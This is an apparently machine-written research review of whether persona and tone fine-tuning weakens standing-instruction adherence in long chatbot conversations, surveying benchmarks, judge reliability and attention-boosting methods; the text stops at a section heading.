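# Does persona and tone fine-tuning weaken instruction following in long conversations?

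## What do persona fine-tuning and instruction adherence mean?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A chat model is a large language model trained further to answer messages in a conversation. *Persona fine-tuning* is additional training that builds a particular character or manner into the model itself, such as a villain for a game or a gentle manner for a counselling service. *Instruction adherence* is the share of a model's replies that satisfy the instructions in force. If a company limits replies to 100 words and 45 out of 50 are within the limit, adherence to that instruction is 90%.

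Persona fine-tuning and instruction adherence may be in tension. A company could train its support assistant to be warm and then find that, thirty messages into a conversation, the replies no longer follow the format it specified at the start. The training might have caused this, but models without such training also follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. Determining whether the training is responsible requires some knowledge of what a chat model receives as input and what fine-tuning changes.

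### How a conversation reaches the model

Every message that goes into a chat model has a role. The three traditional roles are system, user and assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The user's messages come from the person, and the assistant's messages are the model's replies. The *system prompt* comes before both and tells the model how to behave throughout the conversation, usually without the user seeing it. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers like a pirate.

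Suppose a bakery's assistant has the system prompt "You are Rosa, and you help our customers. Always answer in three bullet points." A customer asks whether the shop sells rye bread, and the model replies with three bullet points about the rye loaf, its price and the days it is baked. The customer then asks how long the loaf keeps. To get the next reply, the software joins these four messages into one long string, with markers showing where each message begins and whose it is. It adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the string. The customer's second question does not mention bullet points, so the only reasons to use them again are the system prompt at the top and the example in the first reply.

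The model receives the whole string again for every reply. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer normally sends the full history with each request, and the earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. Researchers use this to place a model at the end of a conversation it never had. Some services now store the history for the developer, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of replies as input each time. The string and the reply together must fit within a maximum length, called the *context window*.

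Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, put the process into a formula:

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reply in round $t$, $p$ is the system prompt, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies, and $u_t$ is the user's new message. $\theta$ stands for the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers learned in training, which stay fixed during a conversation. The history $h$ grows each round, but $p$ usually does not. System instructions normally come before everything else, though developers can also add them later, as Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes.

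### Prompting a persona and training one

A persona can enter the formula in two places. A developer can write it into $p$, which leaves the weights alone, or fine-tune the model, which changes $\theta$. A prompted persona takes little effort to add, and deleting a sentence removes it. A trained persona is present even when the system prompt is empty, which leaves the prompt free for other things.

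Developers can change a model's weights in several ways. The simplest is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which uses example conversations to adjust the weights so that the example replies become more probable, one word or piece of a word at a time. To make a model warm, the developer trains it on warm replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the training stages behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage was SFT on demonstrations by human labellers.

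*Preference training* uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. In the classic version, the developer first uses these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score $r$. Training fits the scores so that a judge prefers reply A to reply B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. *Reinforcement learning* then has the chat model generate replies, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring replies more likely. InstructGPT's developers added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model close to its SFT version. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the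 chat model directly on the pairs.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which limits the numbers that training can change, works with any of these methods. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it, so that an input $x$ produces $W_0x + BAx$. The product $BA$ starts at zero and becomes the change that fine-tuning makes to $W_0$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, adapters of rank 64 (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$) hold about 3% as many numbers as the original. On GPT-3, with a much lower rank and adapters on only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Developers can add, remove or swap adapters, which makes LoRA a handy way to keep several personas for one model.

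In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO, SFT and LoRA to train 11 personas into the weights of three small open models, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and over-apologetic ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and put them in the system prompt of a larger "teacher" model. They used the teacher's in-character replies as the chosen replies for DPO and the small model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones. The newly trained model then generated 12,000 in-character texts, made up of reflections on itself and conversations with itself, which they used for a round of SFT.

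### Persona, tone and instruction

*Tone* is how a reply is worded, as distinct from its content. Lambert gives two answers to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress before also recommending a practice run and some rest. ChatGPT users can choose a tone in the "Base style and tone" setting, where the "Professional" option, for instance, makes the phrasing formal and polished.

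A *persona* is the character that the model presents, including its identity, typical attitudes and manner. The difference between persona and tone often hardly matters. When Maiya and colleagues asked their models where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own voice. But a persona can also include rules about content. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mention a Socratic tutor, which asks students probing questions instead of giving them the answer. If the tutor gives the solution in its usual patient tone, it is no longer following its persona and has also broken an instruction.

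Task instructions are also either one-time requests or *standing instructions*, which apply to every later reply until the user changes or withdraws them. Only standing instructions are at issue in long conversations, because a model can follow them at first and fail to later. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) contrasts a request to find a Spanish restaurant, which the next reply can fulfill, with a standing instruction to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search.

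What a failure means depends largely on how the standing instruction relates to the trained tone. Suppose a developer has trained a model to be warm. "Answer in three bullet points" is unrelated to warmth, "Use no emotional language" conflicts with the training, and "Be friendly and encouraging" asks for the tone the model already has. If the model breaks the rule about emotional language, the operator who wrote that rule has a real problem, but the failure doesn't show that the model has become worse at following instructions in general. Nor does a friendly reply show that the model followed the friendly instruction, since it would have been friendly without it. Averaging results over all three instructions could therefore hide a general decline in instruction following or suggest one that didn't happen.

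Instructions like the bullet points therefore give the clearest evidence, but a persona can still affect whether the model follows them. A model that uses 15 words of a 50-word limit on sympathy has only 35 left for the answer.

### How a program checks an instruction

The most widely used test of instruction following is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or a reply without commas. Each of the 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out tone because, they point out, there is no clear standard for whether a reply obeys "write with a funny tone". A test of tone therefore needs human judges or another language model as judge.

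One IFEval prompt requires an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and a program checks for that exact text at the end. If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match, and the reply counts as a failure even though any human would accept it. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The *strict* score checks the reply as written. The *loose* score also checks versions with the bold marks, the first line or the last line removed, and passes the reply if any version passes. This corrects the error in the email example, but it can also pass a reply that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed.

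The choice between strict and loose scores matters particularly for tone training. For the loose score, Zhou and colleagues strip the first and last lines to remove phrases like "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps.", which a model with a friendly tone is likely to add. A warm sign-off after a required closing phrase fails the strict check but passes the loose one. If tone training lowered only the strict score, most of the damage would probably be friendly phrases added to replies that otherwise followed the instructions.

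A second choice is whether to score by instruction or by prompt. A reply that satisfies two of the three instructions in its prompt scores two thirds by instruction and zero by prompt. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 in late 2023 satisfied 84% of the instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 77% of the prompts.

By 2025, IFEval had become too easy. Even some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had in effect trained for its 25 types of instruction, so in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) they introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts covering 58 new types. One type requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The drop in scores supported their suspicion. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. A high score on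 familiar instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions in general, whether or not it has had tone training.

Neither test measures persistence. IFEval puts the instruction in the same message as the task. IFBench has a three-turn version, in which the user sets a task, receives an answer and then asks for a rewrite under a new constraint, but the constraint is still in the latest message. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put IFBench prompts at the end of long conversations. This tests whether a model can follow a new instruction late in a conversation, not whether it still follows an old one.

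### A lower start or a steeper fall

Tone training could reduce instruction adherence in two ways. It could lower adherence from the first turn (a *starting loss*), or it could leave the first turn unchanged but make adherence fall faster over later turns (a *faster decline*). The invented figures below show an original model and two possible results of training it to be warm.

| Invented example | Adherence at turn 1 | Adherence at turn 41 |
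|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 80% |
| Warm model with a starting loss | 80% | 70% |
| Warm model with a faster decline | 90% | 70% |

At turn 41 the two warm models look identical, each ten points below the original. A test at turn 1 would catch the first and pass the second. Only a comparison of both turns, before and after training, separates them. If adherence falls in a straight line, which is a simplification, the loss at turn $t$ is

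$$\Delta a + \Delta b\,(t-1)$$

where $\Delta a$ is the starting loss and $\Delta b$ is the extra decline per turn. In the example $\Delta a$ is ten points for the first warm model and zero for the second, while $\Delta b$ is zero for the first and a quarter of a point for the second. Nothing prevents a model from having both. A quarter of a point per turn is far too small to notice in a short test, and a developer who checked only single answers before release would have no warning of it.

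Most studies address only part of this question. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) varied conversation length and found that adherence to even a single constraint fell as the conversation grew, but it did not vary tone training. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) ran paired tests of eight models with and without a persona, and strict instruction following was lower with the persona in all eight. Maiya and colleagues did train personas into the weights, but they checked general ability on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which tests a standing instruction. No published study appears to vary both tone training and conversation length while measuring adherence throughout. Any answer has to combine measurements of drift in ordinary models, single-answer tests of models with a trained tone, hundred-turn conversations with prompted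 personas, and comparisons of prompted and trained characters.

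## How is instruction persistence measured, and how much do ordinary models lose?

Many chat models follow a standing instruction about as well at turn 12 as at turn 3, but noticeably less well at turn 50. In the longest test described here, eleven models followed a single instruction an average of 26 percentage points less often at turn 50 than at turn 1, with individual losses from 4.5 to 54.5 points. The studies in this section test models as their developers released them, and vary the conversation length and instructions but not tone training. They show how far adherence falls without that training, which is the baseline for judging a fine-tuned model.

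### From a single reply to a rate of decline

The plainest measure is *per-turn accuracy*, which is instruction adherence at a single turn, taken over many conversations:

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, and $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if the reply at turn $t$ of conversation $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. The decline over fifty turns is $A(1) - A(50)$. This difference doesn't reflect the starting pass rate. A fall from 95% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 45% to 35%, even though the second model already failed in more than half of conversations at turn 1.

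Because a reply has to satisfy every instruction, the number of instructions matters by arithmetic alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, write the score of a reply $r$ to a conversation $x$ with $k$ instructions as a product:

$$\text{pass}(x, r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x, r)$$

Each $v_j$ is 1 if the reply satisfies instruction $j$ and 0 otherwise, which matches IFEval's scoring by prompt. If a model follows each of three rules 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all three only 73% of the time.

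A reply can also obey the standing instruction and still fail to answer the question. Zhu and Yuan give credit only when it does both:

$$J_{i,t} = \text{task}_{i,t} \times \text{rule}_{i,t}$$

They call the average of $J$ *strict joint retention*, $R$. They measured it at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and defined the early-to-late difference as $R(3) - R(12)$. $R$ falls when answers get worse as well as when rules are broken, so it measures usefulness rather than adherence alone.

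None of these scores reveals whether the model had lost the rule or still had it available and did not apply it. Zhu and Yuan separate the two with a *forked test*. They copy the conversation at the turn they want to examine. In one copy the user asks the next question, and in the other the user asks the model to list its current instructions. For the bakery assistant, one copy might ask how rye differs from spelt, to see whether the answer has three bullet points, while the other checks whether the model can still state the three-bullet rule. If $b$ is 1 when the answer obeys the rule and $r$ is 1 when the restatement is correct, the rate of the *recall-compliance gap* over a set of tests $P$ is

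$$G = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P} \mathbf{1}[\,r = 1 \text{ and } b = 0\,]$$

where the bold 1 counts the tests that meet the condition in brackets. The opposite case, $r = 0$ and $b = 1$, is a model that obeys a rule it does not state. The copies have to be separate because a restatement in the main conversation would act as a reminder just before the reply under test.

### Fifty turns with instructions from real users

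Canaverde and colleagues took the instructions for their benchmark, SEQUOR, from a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They removed instructions that suit only a few tasks, that models satisfy without being told, or that model judges disagree on. That left 1,446 instructions, including "Don't use any pronouns" and one to end every reply with "Thank you for asking". Many of their published examples concern tone or character, such as "All responses must be snarky".

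They then drew 200 user profiles and had a language model write 50 questions for each, following the user through an imagined day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so only the instructions tie a late reply to the start of the conversation. The users introduce their instructions in five ways. Two of these have both a five-turn and a ten-turn version, which makes seven sets of 200 conversations, or 1,400 in all. The table shows the ten-turn versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall among the eleven models.

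| How the instructions arrive | Average change, turn 1 to turn 50 (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One at turn 1 | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| Three at turn 1 | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| A new one replaces the old one every 10 turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| One at turn 1, a second at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | −65.4 | −40.0 |
| Additions and replacements at random points | −27.2 | −9.0 |

Canaverde and colleagues write these losses with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, because each is one accuracy subtracted from another. Each set has 200 conversations, so one conversation is worth half a point, and nearly all the losses for individual models are multiples of half a point. Relative percentages would not follow this pattern. A fall from 90% to 64%, for example, is 26 points but a relative loss of 29%. Their abstract also puts the loss on a single instruction at more than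 11%, but the detailed results give 10.5 points for Gemini and only 4.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

GLM-4.7-Flash declined little, but it was not the best at following instructions. When instructions arrived at random points, only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout. Model size is a poor predictor of decline. On a single instruction, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 12.5 points and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 16, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 54.5.

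When the user cancelled an instruction and gave a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation does not stop a model from following an instruction it has just received. But accuracy then fell quickly. By turn 50, only nine turns after the last replacement, it averaged 22.7 points below turn 1. With a single instruction that was never replaced, accuracy fell 26 points over 49 turns. Canaverde and colleagues also noticed that accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn. The cancelled instructions and the replies that obeyed them remain in the history, and may pull the model away from the new instruction.

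The 65-point loss is partly due to the model having one instruction to satisfy at turn 1 and three from turn 21. The conversations that start with three instructions make a fairer comparison. After the third instruction was added, accuracy was lower in conversations where instructions were added one at a time than in those that started with three.

Some of the loss may have occurred because the instruction was no longer in the model's input. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the software kept only the more recent part, so an instruction from turn 1 could be dropped. Most of the tested models have windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Conversations with a single instruction averaged 41,000 tokens, but GPT-oss-120B's averaged 95,000. Dropped instructions cannot explain all of the loss, because GPT-oss-120B still lost 41 points when instructions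 arrived at random points in the conversation and the ones in force were never more than 15 turns old.

### Rules that a model can repeat but does not keep

Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, covers shorter conversations and newer models. They scored 875 replies, 125 from each of seven models. The rules covered numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditional instructions. Later turns stay on the same topic without repeating the rule, and some encourage the model to break it. For example, a user who has demanded exactly three bullet points might then ask for the pros and cons of each approach.

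Average strict joint retention was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady trend in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. Its score fell from 64% to 54%, though the fall is approximate because 54% of 25 replies is 13.5, which is not a whole number. The other six models failed on 32 of 750 replies, about 4%, and three of them scored higher at turn 12 than at turn 3.

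For each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the rule. It did so correctly in 70 cases (88.6%), or in 27 of 32 without Gemini. This recall-compliance gap, where a model breaks a rule it can still restate, occurred in 8% of all 875 replies, or 3.6% without Gemini.

A similar test with research proposals produced comparable results. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for more novelty, a stronger design or an additional component. In separate copies of the conversations, the models restated the briefs with 97.3% accuracy, but many of their final proposals departed from the briefs. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, models restated the brief correctly but stretched or broke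 at least one constraint in 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of pressured runs. About nine in ten of these cases were stretches rather than outright breaches.

Kruthof calls this "knows-but-violates", which may be too strong. The rule is still in the model's input, and a request to list the rules directs the model to it, while an ordinary question does not. A correct restatement shows that the model can still access the rule, so a full context window is not the cause, but it does not show that the rule had any influence on the failed reply.

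The recall half of the test can also give misleading results. In a small extra check by Zhu and Yuan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in six of ten conversations but restated it in only one. In at least one case it refused to state its instructions, which doesn't show that it had forgotten them. Gemini 3.1 Pro restated none of its ten rules in this check, although in the main test it restated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures.

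Zhu and Yuan also give two conflicting sets of averages by type of rule, with persona rules at 95.2% in the first and 89.7% in the second. The second set is probably right, because only it adds up to the 79 failures. In that set, conditional rules average 88.6%, persona rules 89.7%, numerical and format rules 91.4%, and remembered facts 93.7%. Each type had between 11 and 20 failures, a range too narrow to show whether models follow persona rules more or less reliably than format rules.

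Two extensions lengthened the benchmark to 50 turns. The first tested three models on 40 conversations. Between turns 20 and 50, GPT-5.4 fell from 92.5% to 82.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.5% to 32.5%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 100% to 95%. The second left out Gemini and tested the remaining six models on 12 numerical, format and conditional rules, scoring only whether each reply kept the rule. Adherence across the six models was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50, and GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50. The samples are small, so GPT-5.4's ten-point fall in the first extension is four conversations out of 40, and the six models' fall from turn 12 to turn 50 in the second is three replies out of 72.

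At turn 50, the models in that six-model test restated every numerical rule but obeyed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the reply. A model that miscounts its own words might also do so on the first turn, so these failures may have little to do with the length of the conversation.

Repeating the rule often helps. A reminder fully restored compliance in 53% of failed cases for Gemini and at least two thirds for every other model. But the reminder has to be up to date. When a user had changed or withdrawn a rule and an automatic reminder repeated the old version, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 tests, compared with once when there was no reminder.

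### How reliable are model judges?

Most of these studies use another language model to judge at least some of the replies. Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-oss-120B, on answers that other models had written either to satisfy an instruction or to violate it. It accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the violations. If the true adherence is $p$, the judge therefore reports about

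$$0.883\,p + 0.007\,(1 - p)$$

With these error rates, a true fall of 30 points would appear as a fall of about 26. If the errors are equally common at turn 50, they would make a decline look smaller but would not create one. The test used single answers. Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of them by hand, so a few of the judge's apparent errors may be faults in the answers.

Zhu and Yuan's judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of three human raters on 93.3% of 120 replies. GPT-5.4 is also one of the seven models they tested, although they state that the judge never evaluates itself. The effect of this overlap is probably small, because two other judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% and 91.5% of a larger sample.

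Agreement is weaker elsewhere. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same replies on tone, audience and similar requirements. The strictest and most lenient judges' scores for a tested model differed by 7.1 points on average, although all three judges ranked the tested models almost identically. In Kruthof's study, GPT-5.4 graded adherence about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Switching the judge to GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's own "knows-but-violates" rate from 7.9% to 42.1%. Human raters flagged 61 of 486 individual constraints as stretched or broken, while Kruthof's automatic check flagged 26.

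Changing the judge can make adherence appear to decline. Kruthof reports average adherence of 3.77 for a single reply and 3.66 after six turns in which the user only says "Continue". Claude Opus graded all the single replies, but GPT-5.4 graded Claude Sonnet's share of the six-turn conversations, and it scores Sonnet 0.81 lower than Opus does. Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the replies, so the switch could lower the average by 0.12, slightly more than the reported drop of 0.11. User pressure did reduce adherence, which was about 0.33 lower after six turns of pressure than after six neutral turns when the same judges graded both.

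Scores from different judges are not comparable, but changes in score from a single judge usually are. Tone training might be an exception, because it alters the style of every reply and could change how often the judge makes mistakes. Tone does not affect the accuracy of a program that counts words.

### Quiet turns and changed requests

Xu and colleagues tested directly whether longer conversations weaken instruction following and found no effect. Their benchmark, ComplexIF, has 1,245 tasks with one to three instructions that a program can check, in conversations of four to ten user turns. Fourteen models wrote the final reply to each conversation. The share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, which is indistinguishable from no change. The models also followed instructions from the opening turn as often as those given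 just before the end.

The number of instructions mattered much more. The models passed 33.4% of tasks with one instruction, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Individual instructions were no harder to satisfy when there were more of them, so the pass rate fell because the models had to satisfy all of them at once, as the product formula predicts.

Two features of ComplexIF could hide an effect of length. First, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if the model that had written the conversation's earlier replies, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, could produce a final reply that satisfied every instruction within eight attempts. They therefore discarded any task that length had made too hard for that model. Second, the tested models continued conversations in which the stronger model, not they, had written the earlier replies.

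Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of changes to the request. They turned 125 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which the user revises and withdraws requirements before asking for an answer. The model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 0.778 when the final request came in a single message and 0.469 when it had to work out the request from the changes. It scored 0.734 in a control with the same number of turns, in which the user stated the final request at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed.

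Most of the loss therefore came from the changes. The control's small loss came entirely from mathematical word problems, where the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667. Scores on the other kinds of task barely changed or rose. The experiment covers one model and scores a single final answer, not whether the model follows a rule at every turn. Zhang and colleagues also don't state how many changes produced the 0.469. Elsewhere they report 0.367 for the same model on the same tasks with a medium number of changes, though both figures are far below 0.734.

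Outdated requests also hurt performance when the model has the current ones. In the conversations that scored 0.367, Zhang and colleagues inserted an exact statement of the user's current requirements before the final answer and left the old requirements in the history. The score rose to 0.549, still well below 0.778.

In the best-known study of long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues compared giving a model a complete request in one message with revealing the same request piece by piece. Performance fell by about 30% across the models they tested, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). This drop doesn't measure instruction persistence. Unlike a standing rule, a piecemeal request is incomplete until the end, so the model can't have followed it earlier and then stopped. The model may instead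 guess the missing details early and stick with the guess.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also had users revise their requests and switch tasks. After six such steps, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. This study extends the earlier one rather than strictly replicating it. Training seems to help with the original problem of incomplete requests, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes that loss as "largely closeable".

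### Why the results differ

| Study | Length | What changes along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaverde and colleagues | 50 turns | Nothing, with a single instruction | −26 points on average, −4.5 to −54.5 by model |
| Zhu and Yuan | 3 to 12 turns | Nothing | −0.9 points on average, −10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 to 10 turns | Some instructions arrive later | No detectable effect of length |
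| Zhang and colleagues | Same number of turns in both versions | Nothing, or repeated changes | 0.734 without changes, 0.469 with them |

The number of turns explains much of the disagreement between SEQUOR and ComplexIF. If spread evenly, SEQUOR's average loss of 26 points is about half a point per turn, and the loss for its best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is about a fifth of a point per turn. ComplexIF's longest conversations are only six turns longer than its shortest, so these rates would produce losses of about three points and one point. ComplexIF's slope is uncertain enough to allow a decline of up to about 0.4 points per turn. Its result is therefore evidence against a decline at SEQUOR's average rate in short conversations, but not against a decline at the best model's rate.

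The content of the turns matters at least as much as their number. Extra instructions make it less likely that the model will follow them all, and revised instructions leave outdated versions in the conversation. A developer who compares a model fine-tuned for warmth with the original should therefore send both the same sequence of user messages. Otherwise, if one model's users make a few more corrections, the resulting drop in instruction following could look like an effect of warmth.

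Scores also depend on the kind of instruction. In ComplexIF, the models satisfied 37.5% of the format instructions, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, but 90.6% of requirements such as those about tone, scope and persona. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because programs checked the format instructions strictly while model judges assessed most of the others. Even so, scores on a test made up mostly of tone instructions would have little room to rise, and scores on a test of very hard formats would have little room to fall.

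Differences between models are large enough to obscure these effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the worst record in StateTrack-Bench and the best score on ComplexIF's format instructions. An average over several models is therefore a poor substitute for testing the original model before fine-tuning.

The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, a model that drops the required closing phrase at turn 20 can copy that lapse in later turns, because its own replies stay in the conversation. Xu and colleagues put replies from strong models into ComplexIF's conversations, and those replies may often follow the instructions. Models copying their own lapses could therefore account for part of SEQUOR's steeper decline, but so could fading attention to distant text, and neither benchmark can distinguish the two.

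## Why do instructions lose influence as a conversation grows?

Chat models tend to imitate the conversation they are continuing, including their own earlier mistakes. Of the possible causes of instruction drift, this one has the clearest evidence, which comes from experiments that edit the model's earlier replies. Fading attention to the system prompt probably contributes too. The position of an instruction seems to matter less than its content. The experiments behind these conclusions vary conversation length, the text of the conversation or the model's attention, but not tone training, so we can only infer which problems tone training could make worse.

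### How much attention the system prompt gets

For each new token that a chat model writes, its *attention heads* give every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. A token with more weight has more effect on the head's output. When the model writes token $t$, the share of a head's attention that falls on the system prompt is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token system prompt would get 10% of its attention at token 500 and only 1% at token 5,000.

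In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) linked this share to instruction drift in models that are now several generations old. They wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Two copies of the same chatbot, each with one of these prompts, then talked to each other for eight rounds. To measure adherence in a given round, Li and colleagues replaced the partner's message in that round with a test question and had a short program score the new answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", one test question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

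Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed them better, but its adherence still dropped by 10%. Li and colleagues also tracked the share $\pi(t)$ in 12 conversations. It stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If all tokens were weighted equally, the share would instead fall a little with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own tokens have internal representations in the same narrow region as those of the system prompt, while the user's tokens widen that region. They prove this only for a simplified model.

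Li and colleagues found that attention and adherence both fell, but they measured them in different models. The adherence results come from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the attention results come from one of about a thousand heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that this shows only that the two declines occur together. Testing whether the drop in attention causes the drop in adherence would require an experiment that changes attention and measures the effect on adherence.

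### What happens when attention goes up

Li and colleagues did this with a correction called *split-softmax*, which replaces the system prompt's share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

If $\pi$ is 0.10 and $k$ is 0.5, the new share is $0.10^{0.5}$, or 0.316. Every weight in the system prompt grows by a factor of 3.16 and every other weight shrinks to 76% of its former size, so the total is still 1. The correction needs no training, and a smaller $k$ makes it stronger.

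Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompts more closely, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also lowered its MMLU score. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax generally did as well as repetition or better. Li and colleagues also compared the two turn by turn, using only five of the 100 system prompts, and found that split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. In this comparison, extra attention to the original prompt did not fully substitute for repeating it late in the conversation.

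Later methods boost attention in other ways. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which sets a target share of attention for the instructions, normally 10%. Only if they get less than that, it multiplies their attention scores by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which always multiplies the scores by the same number. The table applies the three formulas to a single head.

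| Method and setting | A share of 10% becomes | A share of 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, $k = 0.5$ | 31.6% | 14.1% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 10% | 9.3% |
| InstABoost, multiplier 3 | 25% | 5.8% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on 300 five-turn conversations with instructions adapted from IFEval. Across the models, accuracy dropped by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, SpotLight reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%. These results are the best evidence that attention contributes to the decline over turns, although about half of the average drop remained.

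SpotLight also raised accuracy on single-message IFEval prompts, from an average of 43% to 51% across seven models when scored by prompt. These prompts have no earlier turns, so the improvement cannot come from reversing a decline in attention over a conversation. When extra attention helps a model follow instructions, it may therefore be compensating for a different problem.

Too much attention to the instruction causes a different failure, in which the model adopts the requested tone but neglects the task. In one of Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to sound sad and the question was "How do you define art?" With SpotLight's target at 40%, Llama 3 8B wrote about its deep sadness and never answered the question.

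Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the benefit and the failure as a competition. In their theory, $m$ rules from the instruction compete with $k$ rules implied by the rest of the text (this $k$ is unrelated to the one in split-softmax). Multiplying the instruction's attention scores by $M$ makes it harder for the rest of the text to override the instruction, by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

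With one instruction rule and $M = 5$, the factor is 1.4 when there are nine competing rules but only 1.04 when there are 99. If the theory is right, a fixed boost has less effect as the conversation adds competing material, and the content of that material should matter as well as its length.

### Imitating the conversation so far

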